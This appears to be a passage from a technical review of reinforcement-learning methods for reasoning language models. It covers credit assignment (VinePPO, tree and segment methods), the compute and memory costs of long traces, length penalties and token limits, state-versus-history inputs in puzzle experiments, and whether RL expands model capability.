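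Similar growth in response length under PPO is also not independent evidence that models learn to think for longer. PPO's objective contains no division by length, but Liu, Chen and colleagues found one in all five open-source implementations they checked. They suspect that it came from pretraining code, where every text is packed to the same length and the division is harmless. They fix this by dividing by a constant instead, such as the token limit. Wang and colleagues list seven other training methods that leave out the division by response length.

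### Restarting from the middle of an answer

If some partial answers are more promising than others, a method that can tell them apart should learn faster. PPO uses a critic to estimate how promising each partial answer is. In Samineni and colleagues' experiments, PPO scored 81.9% with DeepSeek-math-7B and 91.8% with Qwen3-8B, within half a point of GRPO both times. This could mean that assigning credit to parts of an answer doesn't help, or that the critic's estimates are poor.

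Kazemnejad and colleagues found strong evidence that the critic was the problem. They ran 256 continuations from each reasoning step to get a near-exact value, and counted the critic's estimate as correct if it was within 0.05 of that value. The critic's accuracy rose to only 65% over training. Given five possible next steps from the same point, it picked the best one only about as often as chance for most of training. Its errors also grew towards the end of an answer, perhaps because later steps are less like its training data.

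Their method, VinePPO, replaces the critic with sampling. It takes the text up to the end of a step, feeds it back to the model, and has the model finish the answer $K$ times, usually nine. The share of correct answers is the estimated value $\hat V$ of that partial answer. Each step then gets the change in value that it caused:

$$\hat A_k = \hat V(s_{k+1}) - \hat V(s_k).$$

A robot usually cannot return to the exact middle of an earlier attempt, but an append-only state is just text, so restoring it takes one copy operation. The deterministic, text-only state that Samineni and colleagues call degenerate makes this method easy to run.

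In one of the paper's examples, the model takes eight steps to find the vertex of the parabola $y = -3x^2 - 30x - 81$. Deciding to complete the square gets an advantage of +0.2, carrying this out in the equation gets +0.5, and the other six steps get 0. The advantages sum to the final reward minus the value of the prompt, because the intermediate values cancel. Here the sum is 0.7, which implies that the model solves this problem about 30% of the time. VinePPO divides that 0.7 between the two steps that raised the chance of success, whereas whole-answer credit without GRPO's division by the standard deviation would give 0.7 to every token in all eight steps.

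The estimates are noisy. In another example, a correct, routine line of algebra gets −0.3 and the next line gets +0.4. With nine continuations per estimate, the difference between two values near 0.5 has a standard error of about 0.24, so chance alone can produce swings of this size.

VinePPO nevertheless beat PPO, GRPO and RLOO on both GSM8K and MATH, a set of competition problems, with models of 1.1 and 7 billion parameters. With the 7B model on MATH, it reached PPO's best accuracy in 2.8 times fewer updates. Each update took 583 seconds instead of PPO's 312, so VinePPO was about 1.5 times faster overall. With the smaller model, it was 3.0 times faster. VinePPO also had higher test accuracy than the other methods at the same training accuracy, and its results improved each time $K$ was raised, from 1 to 3 and then to 9. These gains are good evidence against the strong form of the bandit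 claim, that modelling anything inside the answer is wasted effort.

The responses were limited to 1,024 tokens, and the number of extra tokens VinePPO generates rises quickly for longer ones. If an answer has $T$ tokens in $n$ steps, and each of the $K$ continuations per step is about as long as the text it replaces, VinePPO generates roughly $KnT/2$ extra tokens. With $K = 9$, that is about 45,000 for a 1,000-token answer in 10 steps, and about 40 million for a 30,000-token answer in 300 steps of the same size.

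### Larger steps and shared beginnings

One way to reduce the computation is to estimate values at fewer points. *Segment Policy Optimization* (Guo, Xu and colleagues, 2025) divides an answer into segments that need not match reasoning steps. For short answers, it ends a segment after a fixed number of low-probability tokens, because the value is more likely to change at those tokens. It can also apply the segment's advantage to those tokens alone. This version beat PPO and GRPO by 6 to 12 percentage points on GSM8K. For longer answers, it samples a tree of continuations that branch from shared beginnings, so the same samples help estimate values at several levels. That version beat GRPO by 7 to 11 points on MATH-500. The evaluations allowed contexts of 2,000 and 4,000 tokens, far below the 32,768 with which DeepSeek started training R1-Zero.

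Ordinary GRPO already provides a little of this benefit unintentionally. *GRPO is Secretly a Process Reward Model* (Sullivan and Koller, 2025) points out that answers in a group can start with the same tokens. Suppose two of eight attempts are correct, so each correct attempt has an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong one has −0.58. If both correct attempts and two of the wrong ones open with the same line, the update to that line combines their four advantages, which average +0.58. The line would get the same advantage if training scored it by its own success rate of one half, compared with one quarter for the whole group.

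Their proof assumes one update per batch and equal weight for every token. They report that shared openings were common when they trained a 1.5B model, but two answers stop sharing credit at the first token where they differ. In a trace of many thousands of tokens, most of the text probably still gets only whole-answer credit.

Tree methods create shared beginnings on purpose. *Branching Policy Optimization* (2026) grows one tree per prompt and scores each continuation by its reward minus the average reward of its siblings, the other continuations from the same branch point. If two of three continuations succeed (reward 1) and one fails (reward 0), each success scores 1 − 0.5 = +0.5 and the failure scores 0 − 1 = −1. Everything before the branch is identical, so the comparison reflects only what came after it. Averages over so few siblings are unreliable, so *Tree Search for LLM Agent Reinforcement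 Learning* (2025) combines comparisons within each tree with comparisons across all the trees for a prompt.

*EPIG-Tree* (2026) calls the question of where to branch unresolved and describes earlier methods that branch where the model is uncertain about the next token. Uncertainty is an imperfect guide, since a model may give similar probabilities to two phrasings that lead to the same result, and then give high probability to an algebra mistake that makes the final answer wrong.

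Much of this work now concerns agents. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (2026), a survey of credit assignment methods, lists 31 methods for agents or mixed settings and 21 for reasoning alone. To restart an agent from the middle of a task, the software must restore the state of the environment as well as the text. If the first continuation books the last seat on a flight, the software must return the booking system to its earlier state before a second continuation can start from the same point.

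## What does a state that grows without limit cost in training?

In each training step, the software generates answers with the current model, then runs the model over those answers again to compute the update. In an append-only environment, both parts take more compute as traces lengthen, because every token adds to the state that the model reads for all later tokens.

### Counting the comparisons

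Nearly all current language models use self-attention, the mechanism through which one token affects another. In each layer, the model computes three lists of numbers for every token: a query, a key and a value. It compares a new token's query with the keys of all tokens so far, including its own, turns the results into weights, and uses those weights to average the values.

Ignoring the prompt, the first token needs one comparison, the second needs two, and the $n$-th needs $n$. A trace of $n$ tokens therefore needs

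$$1 + 2 + \cdots + n = \frac{n(n+1)}{2} \approx \frac{n^2}{2}$$

comparisons, so a trace three times as long needs nine times as many.

| Trace length | Comparisons per attention head | Relative to 8,000 tokens | All arithmetic in a 1.5B model, relative to 8,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8,000 | 32 million | 1 | 1 |
| 24,000 | 288 million | 9 | about 4 |
| 96,000 | 4.6 billion | 144 | about 36 |

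The last column is a rough estimate of total computation for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, a small model that DeepSeek trained on R1's outputs and that Aghajohari and colleagues use in their main experiments. The total grows more slowly than the number of comparisons because the rest of the network performs about 3.1 billion operations per token, however long the trace, or two for each of some 1.54 billion parameters. Attention adds about 172,000 operations for each earlier token (4 × 1,536 × 28, using the vector width and number of layers in a copy of the model's configuration on the model-sharing site Hugging Face). Attention requires as many operations as the rest of the network once about 18,000 tokens precede the current one. Over a whole trace, it accounts for half the operations at about 36,000 tokens.

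Quadratic growth therefore mattered little at the 1,024 tokens of *DeepSeekMath*, but it dominates at 96,000. Aghajohari and colleagues timed single steps to estimate how long it would take to train the 1.5B model at about that average length. Their estimate for the append-only run is the equivalent of 27 months on one Nvidia H100 processor, compared with 7 months for their chunked method. They did not have the resources to do the append-only run.

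### Memory

The keys and values of earlier tokens never change, because each token attends only to itself and what comes before it. The software therefore keeps them in the processor's memory instead of computing them again for every new token. This store is the key-value cache, and each token adds the same amount to it:

$$2 \times \text{layers} \times \text{key-value heads} \times \text{head size}.$$

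The first factor of 2 is there because the cache holds both a key and a value. Many models have fewer key-value heads than query heads, so several query heads share one key-value head. The *Qwen2 Technical Report* (2024) gives the smaller cache and faster generation as the reasons for this design. For the 1.5B model in the next generation, the *Qwen2.5 Technical Report* (2024) lists 28 layers, 12 query heads and 2 key-value heads, and the distilled DeepSeek model has the same layout. Dividing the width of 1,536 among 12 heads gives a head size of 128. Each token therefore adds 2 × 28 × 2 × 128 = 14,336 numbers to the cache, which matches the figure for Qwen2.5-1.5B in *Positions Are Not Facts* (2026). At 16 bits per number, this is 28,672 bytes.

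A 24,000-token trace then takes up 0.69 GB and a million-token trace 28.7 GB. Aghajohari and colleagues write that the cache of one million-token trace from this model fills an entire H100, which has 80 GB of memory. Their figure looks almost three times too high, and even with 32-bit numbers the cache would need only 57 GB. In training, though, the model's weights and other data also take up memory. Aghajohari and colleagues are right that the cache grows in proportion to the trace, and it would fill the H100's memory at about 2.8 million tokens.

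### Why generation slows down

A processor generates many traces at the same time, adding one token to each at every step. Suppose it runs $B$ traces with prompts of $p$ tokens and answers of $n$ tokens. At any moment the average answer is half finished, so the cache holds about $B(p + n/2)$ tokens. Aghajohari and colleagues use a model in which each step takes a fixed time $d_0$ plus a time $d_1$ for every token in the cache, which gives

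$$\text{tokens per second} = \frac{B}{d_0 + d_1 B (p + n/2)}.$$

If the software keeps the memory full, $B(p + n/2)$ equals a constant $M$ and the denominator stays the same. The number of traces is then $B = M/(p + n/2)$, so throughput falls roughly as $1/n$ when answers are much longer than prompts. In that case, tripling the answer length triples the number of tokens and cuts throughput to about a third, so generation takes about nine times as long.

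In practice the slowdown is milder at moderate lengths. Aghajohari and colleagues measured 6,000 tokens per second per H100 in an append-only environment with a 24,000-token limit, and 8,500 when no context grew much past 8,000 tokens. Many traces probably ended well before the limit. Generation took 170 of the 248.5 seconds in each append-only step, so it is the first place to try to save time. *DAPO* (2025), a training recipe from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, points out that if the software waits for a whole batch to finish before updating the model, a few very long answers determine how long the batch takes.

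### More actions make noisier updates

The size of the state and the number of actions are separate quantities, although in an append-only environment they grow together. The number of actions affects how noisy the gradient is. Write $u_t = \nabla \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)$ for the contribution of token $t$. Given the state, $u_t$ averages to zero over the possible next tokens, which is also why a baseline leaves the average gradient unchanged. The product of two different contributions therefore averages to zero as well, because the later one averages to zero whatever the earlier one was. For an answer of fixed length $n$, only the squares remain:

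$$\mathbb{E}\Big\| \sum_{t=1}^{n} u_t \Big\|^2 = \sum_{t=1}^{n} \mathbb{E}\|u_t\|^2 = nV,$$

where $V$ is the average squared size of one contribution. This is how a random walk spreads out. With one shared advantage $A$, the gradient from the answer is $A\sum_t u_t$, and its variance is roughly $\mathbb{E}[A^2]\,nV$. This last step is approximate because $A$ depends on the tokens.

He, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *VL Norm*, reach the same result by ignoring covariances between tokens and assuming that every token has the same variance. To check it, they used a 7B model to generate 128 answers to one maths question and measured how far each answer's gradient, for some of the weights in the last layer, was from the average. The squared distance rose in proportion to the answer's length.

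By this estimate, a 24,000-token answer has three times the gradient variance of an 8,000-token one. Unless the gradient is also larger, training needs three times as many samples for an equally precise average. Bounding the state does not shorten the sequence of actions. If the environment deletes old reasoning but the model still writes 24,000 tokens, the sum still has 24,000 terms and one reward. Deletion reduces the compute needed to generate each token, but it does not make credit assignment more precise.

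Length is only a rough guide to the noise, because a token that the model was nearly certain to write adds almost none. Li, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Optimal Token Baseline*, approximate a token's squared contribution as $1 - 2p + \sum_v p_v^2$, where $p$ is the probability of the chosen token and the sum runs over the vocabulary. If the model gives the chosen token 99% and one alternative 1%, the result is 0.0002. If it gives two tokens 50% each, the result is 0.5, or 2,500 times as large. A page of routine algebra may therefore add less noise than one sentence in which the model chooses a method.

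Li and colleagues link this noise to training runs that improve for hundreds of steps and then collapse when the gradient suddenly becomes very large. They use a separate baseline at each token position, giving more weight to answers that have accumulated more noise. If a correct answer has accumulated three times as much noise as a wrong one, the baseline is 0.75 instead of 0.5, so the correct answer's advantage changes from +0.5 to +0.25 and the wrong answer's from −0.5 to −0.75. With four answers per prompt, this method matched the results of ordinary group baselines with 32 and used over 65% fewer tokens. It makes long sequences easier to learn from without changing the environment.

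GRPO's division by answer length also reduces noise from long answers, but causes the length bias described earlier. He and colleagues instead weight each answer by the inverse of its length and rescale the weights to a constant total. Adding this weighting to *DAPO*'s method on Countdown reached the original accuracy in 375 steps instead of 1,000. They call the method unbiased, but the proof assumes that an answer's length is unrelated to the direction of its gradient, which is doubtful when hard problems get long answers.

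### What happens at the token limit

Long traces take a lot of compute, so developers limit their length with a thinking budget. Giving zero reward to an answer that is unfinished when the budget runs out penalises sound reasoning along with bad, as with the training deadlines discussed earlier.

Tight limits can also remove the training signal. If each answer earns a reward with probability $p$, a group of $G$ answers contains both successes and failures with probability $1 - p^G - (1-p)^G$. At $p = 0.5$ and $G = 8$, this is 99%. If a shorter limit cuts off nine in ten correct answers, $p$ falls to 0.05 and only 34% of groups provide any signal. Liu, Dong and colleagues (2025) saw this in *DLER* when they trained a 7B distilled R1 model with a tight limit. At the start, nearly half the prompts had zero reward for all 16 answers. The prompts that still provided a signal were mostly easy,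 so training favoured problems the model could already solve briefly.

Some developers use overlong filtering, which leaves unfinished answers out of the update. In *DAPO*, filtering raised a 32B model's AIME 2024 score from 30 to 36. However, *EasyPPO* (2026) shows that it changes the objective to the average reward among answers that finish. A model that finishes 10% of its answers and gets 90% of those right scores 0.9 on this objective, while one that finishes everything and gets 60% right scores 0.6. In PPO runs that filtered the data for both the policy and the critic, almost all answers eventually hit the length limit.

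Filtering seems to be more useful when the token limit is tighter. *AceReason-Nemotron 1.1* (2025) trained in four stages with limits of 8,000, 16,000, 24,000 and 32,000 tokens. Filtering helped at 8,000, helped less at 16,000, made almost no difference at 24,000 and did harm at 32,000. A plausible explanation is that most answers still unfinished at 32,000 tokens were making no progress, so penalising them was useful.

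*DAPO* also tried a gradual penalty. It is zero up to 16,384 tokens and falls linearly to −1 at 20,480, so a correct answer of 18,432 tokens earns 0.5 instead of 1. Adding it raised the score from 38 to 41. The paper added its changes one after another, so the gains may depend on their order.

In *Batched Contextual Reinforcement II*, Yang, Ma and colleagues (2026) put three problems into one prompt, with a combined limit of 8,000 tokens, and reward the share of problems that the model solves. If the model runs out of room during the third problem, it still gets credit for the first two. This cut the tokens per training step from 975,464 to 174,957 for a 4B model and from 793,832 to 165,788 for an 8B model, compared with training on one problem per answer with a limit of about 32,000 tokens. After the batched training, average accuracy on single problems rose from 75.3% to 77.7% for the 4B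 model and from 68.8% to 69.7% for the 8B model. They did not report the accuracy of the models trained with the longer limit, so the experiment does not show whether the shorter limit leads to lower accuracy than the longer one.

### Keeping the rule and shortening the reasoning

Most work on reducing compute keeps the append-only rule and aims to shorten traces. Cutting a trace's length by 70% removes 91% of its attention comparisons.

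Staged budgets start training with a low limit and raise it later. By the quadratic estimate, a full-length trace takes one sixteenth as long to generate at a limit of 8,000 tokens as at 32,000. The evidence on accuracy is mixed. *AceReason-Nemotron 1.1* used stages successfully, but Aghajohari and colleagues report that the developers of GLM-4.5, an open model, found that stages hurt final performance. The evidence is clearer that keeping the limit low throughout training hurts accuracy. In Aghajohari and colleagues' own append-only runs, a limit of 8,000 throughout gave lower accuracy than 24,000.

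Length penalties change the reward instead. *Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability* (2026) compares two of them with ThinkPrune's hard limit. L1 penalises any difference from a target length that the user can set, and the Kimi team's method compares each answer's length with the shortest and longest in its group.

Length penalties can interact badly with GRPO. When every answer to an easy prompt is correct, the rewards differ only by the bonus for being short, so training rewards only brevity. Dividing by the standard deviation magnifies even a small difference, so two correct answers with rewards of 1.20 and 1.21 get advantages of −1 and +1, the same as if one were wrong.

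Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Penalizing Mistakes*, trained Qwen3-1.7B with a bonus of up to 0.3 for short correct answers. In some runs they also added a length term for wrong answers. The table gives accuracy on MATH-500 and average tokens per answer. Before training, the model scored 88.8% and averaged 5,553 tokens.

| Training step | No term for wrong answers, first run | No term for wrong answers, second run | Weight 0.01 | Weight 0.10 |
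|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 88.6% / 4,678 | 87.8% / 2,778 | 87.8% / 2,879 | 86.8% / 3,874 |
| 800 | 87.0% / 2,977 | 67.8% / 970 | 65.4% / 1,005 | 82.8% / 1,812 |
| 1,200 | 84.4% / 2,255 | 59.6% / 591 | 65.8% / 901 | 66.2% / 1,453 |

Lee and colleagues attribute the collapse to the reward term for wrong answers, since all three runs that had it collapsed, including one with a weight of 0.05. Their explanation assumes that long wrong answers are penalised more than short ones, but their formula for these runs does the reverse. One of the two runs without the term also collapsed, on nearly the same schedule as the run with a weight of 0.01, so the bonus for short correct answers, which all five runs shared, can cause a collapse by itself. Their method reduces this bonus when accuracy drops, and it used 62% fewer tokens on MATH-500 at about the original accuracy.

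Pruning removes only reasoning that looks redundant. *Anti-Length Shift* (2026) cuts unusually long answers during training, but only when every answer in the group is correct, so answers to hard problems keep their full length. On AIME 2024, it matched the accuracy of a leading alternative with a third of the tokens.

Liu, Dong and colleagues argue that the optimiser matters more than the form of the penalty. They gave zero reward to any answer over the length limit. They also normalised advantages across the whole batch, let unlikely tokens gain probability faster, and replaced prompts whose answers were all right or all wrong. The 7B model's answers became over 70% shorter with no loss of accuracy. When they lacked a model's original training data, answers became 55% shorter but accuracy fell on some tasks. They recovered the accuracy by merging the trained weights with the original ones,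 which left answers 47% shorter.

It is hard to tell how much of this shortening the penalties cause. *Stabilizing Efficient Reasoning with Step-Level Advantage Selection* (2026) points out that most of these methods train with a lower token limit than the starting model had, often about 4,000 instead of 16,000 to 24,000, and a low limit may shorten answers even without a penalty.

*On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models* (Nohara, Nakamura and Yokota, 2026) avoids this problem by using the same limit of about 16,000 tokens in every run and varying only the method and strength of length control. Accuracy usually rose with average length, peaked, and then levelled off or fell. For Qwen3-4B-Base on AIME 2024, the best model trained with a length penalty scored 24.7% with about 6,600 tokens, while the unpenalised one scored 19.5% with over 12,000. Picking the best of several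 settings somewhat overstates the penalty's benefit, and for Qwen3-1.7B the unpenalised model did as well as or slightly better than the best penalised one. Still, moderate length control need not reduce accuracy at these lengths.

Longer reasoning did make majority votes more accurate. When Nohara and colleagues sampled many answers to each problem, the most common answer was right more often for the models that reasoned longer, even where the accuracy of single answers had stopped rising. The individual answers also varied more. A developer who takes a majority vote may therefore want longer traces than one who uses a single answer, but the compute needed for every sample would grow quadratically with the length of its trace.

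## Does a growing history make a task harder to learn?

Even with unlimited compute, a long history could slow learning, because the model has to work out the current situation from it. Yuan and Xie make the strongest case for this, starting with a toy problem called the combination lock.

The lock has ten positions in a row and two buttons. At each position, one button moves the agent forward and the other sends it back to the start. Each press earns a reward of −1, except the one that opens the lock, which earns 0 and ends the episode. The agent therefore earns the most by pressing the correct button at all ten positions. Yuan and Xie trained two small neural networks with deep Q-learning, a method that estimates the total future reward of each action. One network received the current position, and the other received the list of earlier presses. The network given the position learned to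 open the lock within 30,000 steps, while the other still could not open it after 800,000.

The network that sees past presses likely struggles because its position depends on which of them were correct. To work out its position from "left, right, right", it must already know the start of the code, which is what it is trying to learn. The network that sees its position has only ten possible inputs, and anything it learns at position 3 applies whichever presses led there. Bad luck is an unlikely explanation, since random pressing gets ten in a row right once in 1,024 tries. At that rate, 800,000 random presses would open the lock about 78 times, even if the agent started again after every ten.

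These networks had no pretraining, and the lock is an extreme case. A language model might recover the state from a list of actions much more easily.

### Sudoku, Sokoban and Futoshiki

Yuan and Xie next trained language models on three puzzles. The Sudoku grids had six blank cells. In Sokoban, the player pushes boxes around a warehouse onto marked squares, and the shortest solutions took 6 to 10 moves. Futoshiki is a number puzzle with no repeats in any row or column and "greater than" signs between some cells. Its grids were 5 × 5, with 8 to 10 blanks.

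The experiment compared three kinds of input. The action-only model received the starting board and a list of moves, the state-only model received only the current board, and the state-plus-history model received the current board and all earlier boards and moves. Each model was first briefly fine-tuned on supervised examples (4,000 for Qwen3-4B) to learn the task and the answer format. It was then trained with GRPO, with eight attempts per puzzle and a reward of 1 for solving it.

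During reinforcement learning, the real puzzle software supplied the boards. For testing, Yuan and Xie replaced it with a separate language model they had trained to predict the next board from the current board and a move.

The table gives results for Qwen3-4B on 100 test puzzles of each kind. The number before the slash is Avg@128, the percentage of 128 attempts that succeeded, averaged over puzzles. The number after it is Pass@128, the percentage of puzzles solved at least once in 128 attempts.

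| Input and stage | Sudoku | Sokoban | Futoshiki |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action-only, after warm-up | 16.1 / 98 | 0.2 / 22 | 0.0 / 5 |
| Action-only, after GRPO | 93.5 / 97 | 2.3 / 4 | 0.1 / 7 |
| State-only, after warm-up | 34.2 / 100 | 0.4 / 28 | 0.1 / 11 |
| State-only, after GRPO | 97.1 / 98 | 76.1 / 81 | 75.0 / 85 |
| State-plus-history, after warm-up | 8.6 / 96 | 1.4 / 61 | 0.3 / 20 |
| State-plus-history, after GRPO | 91.1 / 96 | 57.4 / 67 | 44.4 / 55 |

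On Sokoban, the state-only model beat the action-only model by 73.8 points. It beat the state-plus-history model by 18.7 points, which is the gain from dropping the history. The other 55.1 points came from providing the board, which both of these models received and the action-only model did not. On Futoshiki, providing the board added 44.3 points and dropping the history added 30.6. The Sudoku differences are too small to interpret with 100 puzzles.

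The gain was split differently for the other model, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct. On Sokoban, it scored 1.0% with actions only, 43.6% with states and history, and 89.7% with the state alone, so dropping the history helped about as much as showing the model the board. On Sudoku, it scored 0.0%, 83.0% and 86.0% in the same three settings, so nearly all the gain came from showing it the board. Dropping the history raised the average score in all six combinations of model and puzzle, though sometimes by only a few points.

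Yuan and Xie also tested the models on harder puzzles than they had trained on. On Futoshiki grids with 12 to 14 blanks, Qwen3-4B scored 42.6% with the state alone, 16.9% with states and history, and 0% with actions only. On longer Sokoban puzzles, the history made almost no difference. The state-only model scored 31.6% and the state-plus-history model scored 30.2%.

To find out what the state-plus-history model used, the paper removed parts of its input after training. Without the current board, the model solved almost nothing. With only the current board, its score fell from 89.1% to 39.2% on Sudoku, from 44.2% to 26.6% on Futoshiki, and from 58.2% to 3.1% on Sokoban. The paper concludes that the model relied mainly on the current board. The Sudoku and Futoshiki results fit that conclusion, but on Sokoban removing the history was nearly as damaging as removing the board. The model may have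 depended on both there, or it may have failed because the shortened prompt was unlike anything in its training.

### How histories affect the performance bounds

Yuan and Xie also prove a limit on how far the best policy found in training can fall short of the optimal one. Let $H$ be the number of steps, $\pi^\star$ the optimal policy and $\pi^{(t)}$ the policy at update $t$. For a learner that sees action histories,

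$$J(\pi^\star) - \max_t J(\pi^{(t)}) \le H\varepsilon_{\text{opt}} + H C \varepsilon_{\text{stat}}, \qquad C^2 = \max_{t,h}\, \mathbb{E}_{\pi^{(t)}}\!\left[\left(\frac{d_h^{\pi^\star}}{d_h^{\pi^{(t)}}}\right)^{2}\right].$$

Here $\varepsilon_{\text{opt}}$ is the error from imperfect optimisation, $\varepsilon_{\text{stat}}$ is the typical error in the estimated advantages, and $d_h$ is the probability that a policy has produced a given history and action by step $h$. For a learner that observes states, the bound has the same form, but $d_h$ is the probability of a state and action, and the bound includes an extra term $2H^3\varepsilon_P$, where $\varepsilon_P$ is the probability that the state predictor is wrong.

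The factor $C$ measures coverage. The shortfall depends on the current policy's advantages in situations the optimal policy reaches, but training estimates them in situations the current policy reaches. If the current policy almost never reaches a situation that is common under the optimal policy, $C$ is large and the advantage estimates for that situation may be poor.

For example, suppose an agent moves left or right along a line for 100 steps, and the optimal policy alternates right and left. A random policy produces that sequence with probability $2^{-100}$, which gives $C = 2^{50}$, or about $10^{15}$, for histories. But the random policy is often near the starting point, so at the last step it has about a 4% chance of being in the optimal policy's position and making the same move. This gives $C = \sqrt{1/0.04} = 5$ for states. States are much easier to cover because an enormous number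 of histories end at the same position.

Yuan and Xie use the combination lock to illustrate the difference, but their formula gives the same $C$ for both learners in this example. The optimal policy is at position 10 on step 10, and the only way to get there by then is to press nine correct buttons in a row, so the state has the same probability as the history. Seeing the position must help for some other reason, probably because it lets the learner pool the many histories that end in a reset.

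Both results are upper bounds, so a larger bound for histories doesn't prove that a learner using them will do worse. A network that treats equivalent histories alike may do far better than its bound. The bound for states can also be uninformative. With ten steps and a predictor that is wrong once in a thousand moves, the extra term is 2, which exceeds the maximum total reward of 1 on a puzzle.

### Was the comparison fair?

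Yuan and Xie did not let the models reason before each move. When Qwen3-4B could reason, it wrote out future boards and solved the whole puzzle in its trace, so the external state no longer mattered. An ordinary append-only trace can therefore contain the current state. The closest match to such a trace in their experiments is the model given both state and history. For Qwen3-4B on the two harder puzzles, this model trailed the state-only model by 19 and 31 points, while the action-only model trailed it by about 75. The state-plus-history model also received correct boards from software, whereas a reasoning model has to work out the boards itself and can get them wrong.

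The state predictor also needed a lot of data. Yuan and Xie trained it on 174,000 true transitions for Sudoku, 91,000 for Sokoban and 108,000 for Futoshiki. It worked well, since the state-plus-history model scored within about two points of its scores with the real environment. But comparisons of how efficiently the methods learn should include these examples. They are also easy to generate for a puzzle with fixed rules, but much harder for a mathematical proof.

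Some of the action-only models started with lower success rates than their state-only counterparts. After warm-up, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct solved 0.3% of its Sudoku attempts with actions only and 20.0% with the state alone. If every puzzle had the same success rate, a group of eight attempts would contain a success 2.4% of the time with actions only and 83% with the state alone, so GRPO would have far fewer groups to learn from with actions only. But a worse start cannot explain the gap on Sokoban, where the same model started at 0.5% with actions only and 0.2% with the state alone, then finished at 1.0% and 89.7%.

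Yuan and Xie also varied the length of the warm-up for Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on Sudoku. After 43% of the full warm-up, both models that saw the board could learn from rewards, while the action-only model's reward stayed at zero. Even after the full warm-up, the action-only model never matched the reward that the state-only model reached after the 43% warm-up. With more warm-up, the state-plus-history model caught up with the state-only one. In this case, dropping the history reduced the number of examples needed but did not raise the final score.

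Two further experiments show that the action-only model scored 0.1% on Futoshiki mostly because it failed to learn from sparse rewards. In one, Yuan and Xie fine-tuned Qwen3-4B on 24,000 examples without reinforcement learning. The action-only model scored 57.9%, close to the state-only model's 62.5%. In the other, they skipped the warm-up and replaced GRPO's estimated advantages with the true ones, which were 0 for a move that kept the puzzle solvable and −1 for one that did not. The action-only model then scored 54.8% and the state-only model 64.8%. Qwen3-4B can therefore learn to play from a list of moves if it gets feedback on every move, though giving it the board still helps.

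Sokoban was harder than Futoshiki to learn from a list of moves. After supervised fine-tuning on 20,000 examples, the action-only model scored 2.2% on Sokoban and the state-only model 56.2%. The games may differ because a Futoshiki move names the cell and the number placed in it, so a list of moves almost describes the board. A list of Sokoban moves doesn't show where the boxes are, so the model has to simulate every push to locate them.

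The experiments are strong evidence that showing the model an accurate current state works better than showing it only a list of actions. They are weaker evidence that deleting the history helps once the model can see that state, because the size of the benefit varied with the puzzle, the model and the warm-up.

### Can rewards teach a model something new?

Yuan and Xie present compact states as a way past a "capability ceiling", the idea that reinforcement learning only makes language models more reliable at what they could already do. The usual test is pass@k, the chance that at least one of $k$ attempts is correct. If a model solves a problem with probability $p$, its pass@k is $1-(1-p)^k$, so a problem with $p = 0.02$ has a pass@1 of 2% and a pass@256 of 99.4%. An increase in pass@1 may only mean that the model more reliably finds an answer it could already find with enough attempts.

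*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared models before and after RLVR on mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. The trained models did better with one attempt per problem ($k = 1$), but the base models overtook them with many attempts (large $k$). The base models could also already plausibly produce the trained models' reasoning. Distillation, which trains a model on a stronger model's outputs, did add new reasoning patterns.

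There is also a theoretical reason to expect a limit. Foster, Mhammedi and Rohatgi (2025), in *Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?*, study training with a penalty of weight $\beta$ for drifting from the base model. In Yuan and Xie's summary of the result, finding a near-optimal policy can require a number of samples of at least the order of

$$\min\left\{ C_{\text{cov}},\; e^{R_{\max}/\beta} \right\},$$

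where $R_{\max}$ is the largest possible reward and $C_{\text{cov}}$ is the largest ratio between an answer's probability under the optimal policy and under the base model. If the optimal policy almost always gives an answer that the base model gives once in a million attempts, $C_{\text{cov}}$ is about a million. With a reward of 1 and the $\beta$ of 0.001 that Yuan and Xie used, the exponential is far larger, so coverage sets the limit. Training can then cost about as much as sampling from the base model until it happens to find the answer. This is a worst-case result, and particular problems may be much easier.

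Work from 2026 supports both sides. In *What Outcome RL Buys*, Yang (2026) compared 20 released models with the earlier reasoning models they were trained from, and divided each gain in pass@1 into three parts: finishing within the token limit more often, being right more often when finished, and solving problems that the earlier model got wrong in all eight attempts. After subtracting problems that only the earlier model solved, the third part added at most 2.1 percentage points on any of four test sets. The trained models alone solved 144 physics problems, but only 3.5% of these cases held up when Yang drew new samples or read the solutions. At limits of 4,000 and 8,000 tokens, which the earlier models often reached before finishing, finishing within the limit more often accounted for 82% of the change.

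*Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (Chen, Zheng et al., 2026) argues that pass@256 can fall even when a model gains new abilities. If a model solves a problem once in eight attempts, its estimated pass@256 on that problem is already almost 1. More training on the problem can barely raise it, but can make the model's answers less varied and so reduce its chances on other problems. On two harder benchmarks, continuing training from epoch 5 to epoch 20 raised average pass@1 only from 37.3% to 37.7% and lowered pass@256 from 75.2% to 70.6%.

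They also found that some problems the base model had failed in all 256 attempts became solvable during training, although more problems changed from solvable to unsolved. Chance accounts for some of these changes, since a model that solves a problem once in 500 attempts on average has a 60% chance of failing 256 times in a row. In a better test, training only on problems with no success in eight attempts raised pass@256 above the base model's on the harder benchmarks. A model would learn nothing from these problems under ordinary GRPO, but Chen, Zheng and colleagues gave wrong answers a reward of −1 without subtracting the group average, so training could still make those answers less likely.

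*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Cai, Fang and colleagues, 2026) trained models in three rounds. Each round fine-tuned the model on a teacher's worked solutions to 20 problems at the edge of its ability, then ran GRPO on problems of suitable difficulty. Across five models, this raised average pass@256 by 9.8 points over the base, while plain RLVR lowered it by 0.5. The teacher's solutions contain information that the base model may not have had, so the result agrees with Yue, Chen and colleagues' finding about distillation. It does not show that rewards alone would have produced the gain.

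Tools may matter too. In *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?*, Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026) trained an agent to answer questions that need two searches, with the second depending on the result of the first. Given 64 attempts per question, the trained agent solved 81 of 100 questions and the base model solved 77. The trained agent solved five questions that the base model missed, and missed one that the base model solved. If each of these six differences were equally likely to favor either model, a split at least this uneven would happen about 22% of the time, so this is weak evidence. On mathematics without tools, both models solved 84.

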